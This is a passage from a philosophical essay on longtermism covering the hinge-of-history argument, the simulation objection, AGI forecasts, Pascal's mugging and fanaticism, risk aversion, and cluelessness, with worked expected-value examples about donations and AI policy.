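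His objection is strongest for numbers far larger than the accessible universe could hold. Ordinary evidence can overcome a penalty of 1 in 100 trillion. For example, a shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 10⁶⁸ orders, yet a player can be confident of the order after looking at the cards.

MacAskill uses the same example to explain why the hinge claim is still suspicious. If the cards come out in perfect order, the player should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if we seem to be among the most influential people ever, we should look for another explanation that would make this appearance likely, and the simplest is that we have reasoned badly.

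### The simulation objection

Another explanation is that we live in a simulation. People in the distant future might simulate their own history, and MacAskill suggested in 2019 that they would be most interested in the periods that decided its course. If so, most people who seem to live at the hinge might be simulated, and their world might end when the simulation does. MacAskill was more inclined to think that some of the arguments for the hinge are weak.

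Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that the possibility that we live in a simulation greatly reduces the advantage of working on the far future. The larger the future is, the more simulations it could contain, and the less likely we are to be living in the original history.

The pandemic programme described by Greaves and MacAskill would save 200 million future lives per $100 if 10²⁴ people will live. Suppose that one in a million of those lives takes place in a simulation of our period, and that each simulation contains 10 billion people. There would then be 100 million simulations, and we would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of living in the original. The expected gain per $100 would fall from 200 million lives to 2. If the future were a million times larger, there would be a million times as many simulations,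 and the gain would still be 2 lives. Mosquito nets would save 0.025 lives per $100 in either case, provided simulated people are conscious and can benefit from nets too.

In this example, the pandemic programme still does 80 times as much good as the nets. It would do less good than the nets if more than about 1 in 12,500 lives took place in simulations of our period.

Perhaps nobody will run such simulations, because simulated minds can't be conscious or because it would be cruel to recreate a history full of war and disease. A 1% chance of this would bring the expected gain back up to 2 million lives, unless we should think ourselves more likely to exist in worlds with more people, as one reply to the Doomsday Argument holds. By that reasoning, a world with 100 million simulations of our period is about 100 million times more likely to contain us than a world with none, so the 1% chance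 adds almost nothing. People who use this reply to defend a large future therefore have more trouble answering Tomasik's argument.

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill took the idea of a decisive near future much more seriously. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he contrasted two ways of forecasting. One assumes our time is ordinary and broad trends will continue, while the other works from a detailed understanding of what drives events. He had compared them informally and found that the second had done better on the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far stronger since 2017. Models were doing well on tests of their ability to do machine-learning research, which would let AI speed up its own development.

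He added that investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, and he expected unusually fast progress while it lasted. This answers his earlier complaint that nothing distinguished the present from the next few centuries. The comparison of forecasting methods is weaker evidence, because he kept no formal record, and predicting AI progress successfully doesn't show that anyone can tell which events will still matter in a million years.

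In his work for Forethought, he estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century. This is a large change of emphasis from 2019, but it doesn't commit him to the hinge claim, since people may have little influence over what gets settled.

### Current forecasts for AGI

Forecasts for AGI vary widely, partly because forecasters define it differently. In 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

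In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect faster progress. In November they forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

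A panel of experts and skilled forecasters was much more cautious in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a human. This is less demanding than doing every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

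The 2050 date is probably too late. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before much of the year's progress. Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and finds that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

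An early date for AGI doesn't imply an early date for lock-in, which would also require people or AI systems to gain lasting control. It doesn't imply a high risk of extinction either. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%, although no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

### Saving with a deadline

A nearby deadline weakens the case for saving. Money that earns 5% a year grows by only about a fifth in four years. Let h be the yearly chance of an event, such as extinction or a hostile lock-in, that would make the savings useless. After a year, each dollar saved is worth

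1.05 × (1 − h)

dollars in expectation. Saving therefore pays only if h is below about 4.8%, assuming that opportunities to do good stay the same. At 0.1% a year, saving is clearly better. Someone who sees a 50% chance of such an event within ten years faces an average of about 6.7% a year, and should spend now.

The threshold is higher if later people will know much better how to use the money. It is also higher if AGI makes the economy boom without locking anything in, because investors might then earn far more than 5%. A person who expects AGI by 2030 could therefore still have good reason to save if they think lock-in is unlikely to follow for a long time.

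## Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Money spent now on the far future will almost certainly change nothing. The case for spending it anyway is that a payoff of 10²⁴ lives makes up for the terrible odds. Critics see this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, because if a large enough payoff can outweigh any improbability, anyone can justify almost anything by describing a large enough payoff.

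### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the worry as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, containing 10 livres, and promises to bring him many times that amount the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the money. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but this doesn't persuade Pascal, who doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

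The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers happy days of life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger both has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He considers 10 livres as good as one happy day, and 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. The mugger promises him 10¹⁸ extra days. Pascal's expected gain is

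10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

so he hands over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed and named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, but had no satisfactory solution. Pascal could have replied that bigger promises are less believable, as he did when the offer was in money. But this would protect him from every offer only if the probability he gave them fell at least as fast as the promises grew. Hanson's penalty on extraordinary influence is meant to ensure that it does.

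That reply is less useful when the estimated payoff is based on astronomy rather than a stranger's word. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. This mugger, who has no magic powers, appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

Greaves and MacAskill pose the problem as a moral choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 1 million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take the gamble, you will almost certainly save no one, and 1,000 people you could have saved will die. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the 1,000.

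Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good, a chance of a large enough payoff is better, however small the chance. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is committed to it. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively stand by their argument despite this, partly because the alternatives to fanaticism also look bad.

### A series of good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, and otherwise nothing. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

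| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

After 50,000 trades you die that night, as you could have predicted. Each trade looked excellent, but together they replaced a guaranteed year of life with almost certain death.

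There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). The second is to refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. This means that at some point no finite payoff, however large, would make up for a very slightly lower chance of success. The third is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This denies that "better than" is transitive, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If the first ticket were also better than the last, no ticket would be best, because you could always trade the one you had for a better one.

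The same problem arises with different numbers. If each trade reduced the probability by only a millionth of its current value, the devil would need more trades to ruin you, but each would be even harder to refuse. The problem also arises if the payoff is lives saved or centuries of flourishing civilisation.

### What it costs to refuse

Timidity is the natural choice for someone who wants to resist the mugger, but it has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas describe a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and saves 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 lives, but it would then malfunction one time in a hundred and save only 999. A second adjustment raises the usual figure to 100,000 and lowers the figure for a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody when it malfunctions.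 Each adjustment seems worth making, since it multiplies the usual result by ten and saves one fewer life in a rare malfunction. But someone who prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 9.9% chance of saving any number has to reject at least one of them.

Timid people must also care about places they cannot affect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a million people will come to exist in a distant galaxy, whatever we do. We can choose between two plans for our own galaxy. Plan X creates a million trillion people if the distant million exist. Plan Y creates a million people if a different event occurs, which has a probability of one in 100 trillion.

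| People in both galaxies | Distant million exist (1%) | Plan Y's event (1 in 100 trillion) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | a million trillion, plus a million | 0 | 0 |
| Plan Y | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |

For our own galaxy, X is clearly better, because it offers a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability. But if we count both galaxies, Y offers a very slightly higher chance that a million people will exist, while X offers a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger number. In at least one case of this kind, the existence of people a timid person will never meet and can't influence forces them to deny that X is better.

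*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) raises another problem for people who reject tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If they would still give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough lives, then multiplying every payoff by 1,000 reverses their preference, even though the two choices have the same structure.

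If people who reject fanaticism would prefer any sure good, however small, to the long shot, they must accept that for some pair of probabilities, as close together as we like, no payoff at the lower one is better than the most trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to believe than fanaticism.

These arguments don't rely on the premise that people should maximise expected value, so they can persuade someone who doubts it. They show that rejecting fanaticism has odd implications, but not that those implications are bad enough to justify accepting fanaticism. Someone may find it less absurd to have an odd preference about distant galaxies than to let 1,000 people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous payoff.

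### Russell's objection

The argument about distant galaxies depends on separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same uncertain background to both. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that this principle leads to a contradiction when the number of happy lives is all that matters.

The proof uses a version of the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Gamble W creates 2 happy lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Gamble X has the same probabilities but always creates one life fewer than W, so its possible results are 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than X, and it is also better than Y, another gamble with the same probabilities and results as X.

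By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But we can link X and Y using an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each gamble still has the right probabilities, since half the time it creates 1 life and the rest of the time it creates 3, 7, 15 and so on. However the coins land, X and Y together create

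1 + (2W − 1) = 2W

lives, exactly as many as the two copies of W. The two copies of W would therefore have to be better than something that always produces the same result.

So separability can't be true without restriction. Russell finds a similar fault in another of Wilkinson's arguments, that people who reject fanaticism may not rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more. In both cases, a restricted version of the principle can still support fanaticism. For example, Russell's contradiction requires gambles with infinitely many possible results, while the argument about galaxies requires only gambles with a few. A fanatic can keep separability for the simpler gambles, but then has to explain why such an intuitive principle fails for the others. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

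### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. Monton argues that we live only once. The average result of a gamble approaches its expected value over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with extreme long shots. A person who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every day for 80 years would have about a 1 in 34 million chance of ever winning.

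Wilkinson accepts that this may be a good reason for caution when only your own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people. If 8 billion people each took such a gamble every day for 80 years, more than 200 would probably pay off.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose someone follows a rule of ignoring every outcome with a probability below 1 in 100,000. A 50% chance of ten happy years is above that threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. If we list these separately, the rule makes the 50% chance worthless. The possible futures of a civilisation that lasts a billion years can be divided up in the same way.

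Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only extreme results. A result is in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. We rank options by the expected value of everything between the tails, and use the tails only to break ties. It no longer matters how finely we divide the outcomes, but the cutoff is still abrupt. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also permits long shots that are barely more likely than the ones it excludes.

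Accepting this rule weakens the argument about stakes only a little. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a donor can raise that by one in ten billion. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, neither survival nor extinction is in a tail, because both are far more likely than that. The donor's effect therefore counts in full. The rule might, however, exclude the largest futures. Someone who puts the chance of humanity ever settling space below the threshold would have to ignore that possibility, and might count only the 10¹⁴ lives that could be lived on Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, money spent on making AI safe would then still do 4,000 times as much good as money spent on mosquito nets.

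To block the argument, people would have to ignore small probabilities that their own action makes a difference, rather than small probabilities that the world turns out a certain way. This separate rule has its own problems, particularly when many people act together.

### Risk aversion and bounded utility

A risk-averse person prefers saving 10 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 9 or 11. In the standard theory, this is because each extra life adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people is much worse than saving 1,000 for certain, but the same chance of saving 10²⁸ people would be better. Ordinary risk aversion raises the payoff a long shot needs to be worth taking, but only an upper limit on utility can rule out every long shot.

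An upper limit on value, as we have seen, makes our choices depend on distant populations. A limit on utility causes similar problems even at ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit, and a coin toss will give you either those years or an hour of misery. You can raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by making the misery one second longer. If the original prize would bring you close enough to the limit, you must refuse, because the additional years would add less utility than the extra second of misery would take away.

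In a rival theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, people adjust the probabilities instead of the payoffs. In one version, a person squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as 10⁻²⁴. This person would also turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance at a quintillion lives but accept the same chance at 10²⁸.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion generally strengthens their case, since the work they have in mind prevents catastrophes. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a risk-averse person squares the probability of survival before weighing it. The person treats the chance as 0.9² = 0.81, and a small increase in the chance of survival counts for 1.8 times as much as it would for someone who uses the actual probabilities. Squaring would instead make a tiny chance count for less if there had been no chance before.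 Small increases also count for less if humanity will probably die out. If survival has a 40% chance, a small increase counts for only 0.8 times as much.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney has suggested replacing the requirement to maximise expected value with a much weaker one, that people avoid stochastically dominated options. They may otherwise choose as they like. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Hardly anyone thinks choosing a dominated option is rational.

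This is less permissive than it seems. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10 million lives doesn't by itself dominate saving 1,000 for certain, because the safe option is more likely to save at least one person. But nobody knows how much value there is in the rest of the universe, and adding this uncertain background to both options changes the comparison. Saving 1,000 lives lifts the total over a particular level only if the background falls short of it by 1,000 or less. Suppose the uncertainty is so wide that the chance of this is never more than one in a million. The gamble lifts the total over the same level if it pays off and the background falls short by 10 million or less, and the chance of both might be about ten in a million. If the probabilities of very high and very low totals decline slowly enough as the totals become more extreme, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option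 to reach every level, so it dominates.

An extreme long shot with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success can't raise the probability of reaching any given level of value by more than one in a trillion, however many lives are at stake. The safe option raises some of those probabilities by one in a million, so the long shot doesn't dominate it, and people may refuse the long shot.

This result is attractive because it supports ordinary expected-value reasoning without requiring anyone to pursue every tiny chance of an enormous payoff. But wider background uncertainty makes more long shots compulsory again, and estimates of the number of future lives alone range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵. The calculation also assumes that the background is independent of the choice, which isn't true of preventing extinction, because whether humanity survives may determine much of the total value.

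*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that we can reasonably set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as people have done for most of history. This is a fair response to the example of the devil's tickets, since nobody will ever be offered them. It is less helpful to a government or donor choosing between real programmes, who still needs a way to decide which chances are too small to matter.

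Moral uncertainty creates a further problem for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose you give some credence to several moral theories and weigh them by expected utility, as some philosophers recommend. Your overall utility is then a weighted sum of each theory's utilities. If utility has no upper limit in even one theory, the sum has none either, so you will act like a fanatic despite being almost sure that fanaticism is false. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty.

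The question remains open. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill described research on alternatives to fanaticism as embryonic. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) brings together supporters and critics from several disciplines, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a response to the book, criticizes most of it for giving fanaticism little attention.

### Infinite payoffs

Infinity poses a particular problem for fanatics, who must give up any finite good for even the slightest chance of an infinite one. Suppose a fanatic prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous but finite number of happy years to a guaranteed century of happy life. The same chance of living happily forever must be at least as good, so the fanatic also prefers that to the guaranteed century. The same reasoning applies to any probability above zero and any finite alternative.

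In a moral example from Wilkinson, you can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow blissful lives to continue without end. Even if your donation has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, its expected value is infinite.

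Taking tiny probabilities of infinite payoffs seriously might not change what people should do today. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to find an infinite good if there is one, so fanatics should probably still try to protect civilisation. But the fanatics' reasons would be peculiar. For instance, their main reason not to smoke would be that they might live until someone discovers how to give them infinite value.

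A very advanced civilisation might have to choose between building a magnificent utopia and spending its resources looking for an infinite payoff that it believed almost certainly did not exist. If its people were fanatics, they would keep looking as long as they thought there was any chance of finding it.

### Whether the argument needs tiny probabilities

This matters mainly because the case for protecting the far future can rely on tiny probabilities. The future may be very unlikely to be large, and an effort may be very unlikely to affect it. Tarsney's model of how long effects last combined both possibilities, and under cautious assumptions the case depended on a chance of 2 in 10²⁰.

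Greaves and MacAskill's examples imply very different odds. By their figures, $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. The table compares this with their figures for pandemics and for finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. The last column shows how many lives must be at stake for each programme to match the cost-effectiveness of mosquito nets, which save one life per $4,000.

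| Programme | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Lives that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 25 billion |
| Health systems, $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 140 trillion |
| Asteroid search, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 90,000 trillion |

The case for the AI programme doesn't depend on an astronomically large future population. Of the 25 billion lives it requires, about 8 billion belong to people already alive, and the other 17 billion would be born within two centuries at a rate of 10 billion births per century. Even if the money were 1,000 times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill suppose, the case would require only 25 trillion lives, a quarter of the number Newberry expects if humanity stays on Earth for a million years.

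Finding the remaining asteroids is the opposite case, with much better evidence but a minute chance of preventing extinction. The chance is minute even if a whole society took it on, because large impacts are so rare and most would probably leave survivors. Valued purely for preventing extinction, the search is a better choice than mosquito nets only if the expected future is about 900 times larger than a million years on Earth.

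Work on lock-in need not involve extreme odds either. Suppose one treaty has a 10% chance of settling which values last, and a large campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving that treaty. The campaign then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of improving the values that last. Nobody has measured such a probability, but uncertainty about it doesn't make it tiny.

Greaves and MacAskill compare a 1 in 100,000 chance with the risks that people guard against every day. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. This shows that people don't and shouldn't ignore such probabilities. But a helmet costs very little, whereas $1 billion spent on a 1 in 100,000 chance could instead buy mosquito nets that would save about 250,000 lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives a similar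 choice as an example of what might seem fanatical. Still, anyone who thinks 1 in 100,000 is too small a chance must also explain why a government should prepare for other disasters that are equally unlikely.

### One donor among many

A single donor faces much longer odds. If a donation's effect is proportional to its size, $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance of averting the AI catastrophe. (Greaves and MacAskill get this figure from a $10 billion programme, but it matches the $1 billion in their earlier estimate.) Few everyday decisions depend on such a small probability. Even wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and people may have other reasons to wear one.

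Greaves and MacAskill accept that the odds may be problematically small for an individual but not for a society. They are inclined to trust the judgement about society, because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Wilkinson cites several studies that support this. Jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. Many people also judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. Intuitions that miss these differences are unlikely to be a good guide to whether a probability of one in ten billion is too small.

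More directly, suppose 100,000 people each have $10,000 to give, and all agree that $1 billion for AI safety would be money well spent. If each ignores any chance below one in a billion of making a difference, none will give to it. They will all buy mosquito nets instead, and together produce a result that each considers worse. Soldiers and voters are in a similar position, since one person rarely changes the outcome of a war or an election.

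A donor controls only their own money, but their chance of making a difference is small whether or not others give, and if early donations do the most good, it is smaller when others give more. If a gift is fanatical when made alone but reasonable as part of a large programme, its merit depends on what other people do, even when their giving doesn't improve its odds. Timidity looked strange because of a similar dependence on distant galaxies.

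It seems better to judge the gift by the odds of the whole programme, and doing so also shows how the donor's case differs from Pascal's. If 100,000 people each gave their wallets to a different mugger, and their chances of repayment were independent, the chance that any of them would be repaid would still be only one in 100 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the odds for AI safety are a million times better, so a donor who accepts those figures is not being fanatical. The asteroid search, at one in 300 billion, has even worse odds than the 100,000 people have together if its only purpose is to prevent extinction, though governments have other reasons to look for asteroids that could destroy a country.

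## When the argument supports opposite actions

An action that is likely to affect the far future might make it either better or worse. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay that still supports work on existential risk, gives the example of NATO's support for Ukraine. Supporting Ukraine might provoke a nuclear war with Russia, but backing down after Russian threats might teach other dictators that such threats work, and so make a later nuclear war more likely.

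With a little imagination, critics say, anyone can describe a route from an action to a better future, and another from its opposite.

### Speeding up or slowing down AGI

A government whose companies lead in AI could help them speed up or force them to slow down. Either policy could raise or lower the odds of the two bad lock-ins that Greaves and MacAskill fear from advanced AI: a takeover by the AI, and permanent rule by an authoritarian country that develops it first.

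| Policy | How it could improve lock-in | How it could worsen lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | A democracy reaches AGI before an authoritarian rival | Developers have less time to learn how to align AI, and governments have less time to agree on limits to power |
| Slowing down | There is more time for alignment research and treaties | The rival catches up, or whoever enforces the delay entrenches their own power, much as in the Strong World Government case |

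Suppose a future shaped by the democracy is worth 100, one shaped by the authoritarian rival is worth 20, and an AI takeover is worth 0. If the government speeds up, there is a 20% chance of a takeover. If no takeover happens, there is a 20% chance that the rival wins. The expected value is

0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 67.2.

Slowing down cuts the chance of a takeover to 15% but raises the rival's chance to 26%, which gives

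0.85 × (0.74 × 100 + 0.26 × 20) = 67.32.

Slowing down is slightly better, but several small changes would reverse the verdict.

| Assumption changed | Speeding up | Slowing down | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 67.32 | Slowing down |
| A delay raises the rival's chance to 27% | 67.2 | 66.64 | Speeding up |
| The rival's future is worth 15 | 66.4 | 66.22 | Speeding up |
| A future run by the AI is worth 3 | 67.8 | 67.77 | Speeding up |

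If 100 units stand for 10²⁴ lives, changing the rival's chance by one percentage point turns an expected gain of about 10²¹ lives into a loss of more than 5 × 10²¹.

The figures are deliberately close to break-even. Someone who thinks a delay would halve the chance of a takeover, to 10%, should favour the delay unless it raises the rival's chance above about 32%. How easily the conclusion could change therefore depends on how uncertain the probabilities are, and nobody can measure them reliably.

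### Effects that cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that our ignorance of long-run effects is a problem for every action, however small. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the point with a story about Johann Kühberger, a director of music at Passau cathedral. Kühberger told his successor that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a brave and kind act led to millions of deaths. So did every earlier event that put Kühberger beside the river that day, including his parents' decision to conceive a child when they did.

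Almost any action can have effects on this scale, since even a brief delay can change who is later born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) rejects two reasons for ignoring such effects. The effects don't die away, because an action changes the identities of more people in each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If an action has n independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n, so a million such effects typically add up to about a thousand times the size of one.

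Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another, but we can still compare their expected values. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. If the two possibilities are equally probable, helping has the higher expected value because it benefits her. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

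Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you know nothing about. The chance that the book is red is 50% if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 10% if you list ten colours.

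Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but we can't do without some version of it. Medical researchers, for example, often interpret a trial by starting from probabilities that favour no particular result. Nobody has stated exactly when such reasoning is legitimate, but the old lady seems a clear case, because each story about helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping her.

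### Reasons on both sides

The stories about AGI don't match in this way. There are specific reasons to think slowing down would improve the long-run future, quite different reasons to think it would make things worse, and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

Greaves's main example is giving out mosquito nets. Nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, although parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. We can't assume that the arguments that the world has too many people cancel the arguments that it has too few, because the two sets of arguments aren't symmetrical.

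*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Greaves, however, wonders whether even complex cluelessness matters much. A government deciding whether to go to war and a student choosing a degree also face conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them. Most people in these positions use their judgement without feeling paralysed, and perhaps donors should do the same.

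### Options that can't be ranked

One way to use judgement is to make a best guess at every probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) notes that Greaves allows that this may be right, while Mogensen calls it naive. Mogensen thinks our evidence about the far future is too poor to justify precise probabilities. A reasonable person might instead have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence.

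In the AGI example, suppose the evidence is consistent with any figure from 24% to 30% for the rival's chance after a delay. Slowing down is then worth between 64.6 and 68.68, while speeding up is worth 67.2. Slowing down is better at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so neither policy ranks above the other.

The two policies are not tied either. If they were exactly equal, any small advantage would make one of them better. But suppose slowing down would also save a million people from accidents. If 100 units stand for 10²⁴ lives, this adds only 10⁻¹⁶ units, and the policies remain unranked.

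We then need a rule for choosing. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. It permits both policies here. A stricter rule would forbid any option that does worse than another on even one function, leaving the government no permissible option. A more cautious rule would choose the option with the best worst case. That would be speeding up, with 67.2 against 64.6, but the rule requires people to always act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct.

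The maximality rule has problems too, as an example from the philosopher Adam Elga shows. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from 10% to 80%, and you know you will be offered two bets in quick succession. One wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the other wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees you $5. But the expected value of the first bet could be anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. The rule therefore lets you turn down each bet and miss the guaranteed $5. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback but knows of no rule that is better overall.

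Mogensen uses the rule to compare two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children for about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out mosquito nets and saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The nets seem clearly better until we include the distant future. If 10²⁴ people will live, raising the chance of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point means 10,000 fewer lives in expectation. Nobody can rule out that nets have an effect this large, in either direction, through population, economic growth or technology. Mogensen thinks that granting wishes will therefore have the higher expected value on some reasonable probability functions, in which case the maximality rule permits a purely impartial donor to give to either charity.

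A larger future can't solve this problem. Let a be the improvement in the odds that an action is meant to produce, s the net change from its side effects, and V the value at stake. The long-run gain is

(a + s) × V.

If s could be anything from −b to b, the gain is certain to be positive only when a is greater than b, however large V is. Increasing V only makes the action's near-term benefits too small to determine whether it is worth taking.

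Mogensen suspects that projects aimed directly at the far future face the same difficulty, since there is little evidence that they achieve their aims. The argument is less persuasive for these projects than for mosquito nets. Any effect of nets on extinction is a side effect, so *a* is close to zero. AI safety research is meant to change the odds of catastrophe, so the argument applies to it only if its side effects might be as large as its intended effect. Mogensen admits that he can't prove our credences should be so spread out. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but can't find a decision theory that both supports them and accounts for our uncertainty about the far future.

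### Considerations nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that we can at least list the important possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill discuss people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They would probably not have thought of helping science to develop sooner, and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be missing something just as important, a problem called unawareness.

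Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons why unawareness doesn't undermine expected value. Every model leaves out detail, and failing to consider a distinction is much like lacking any other piece of information. A model can also include a "catchall" possibility for everything we haven't thought of. And we can still compare the options we know about, even if nobody has considered the best one.

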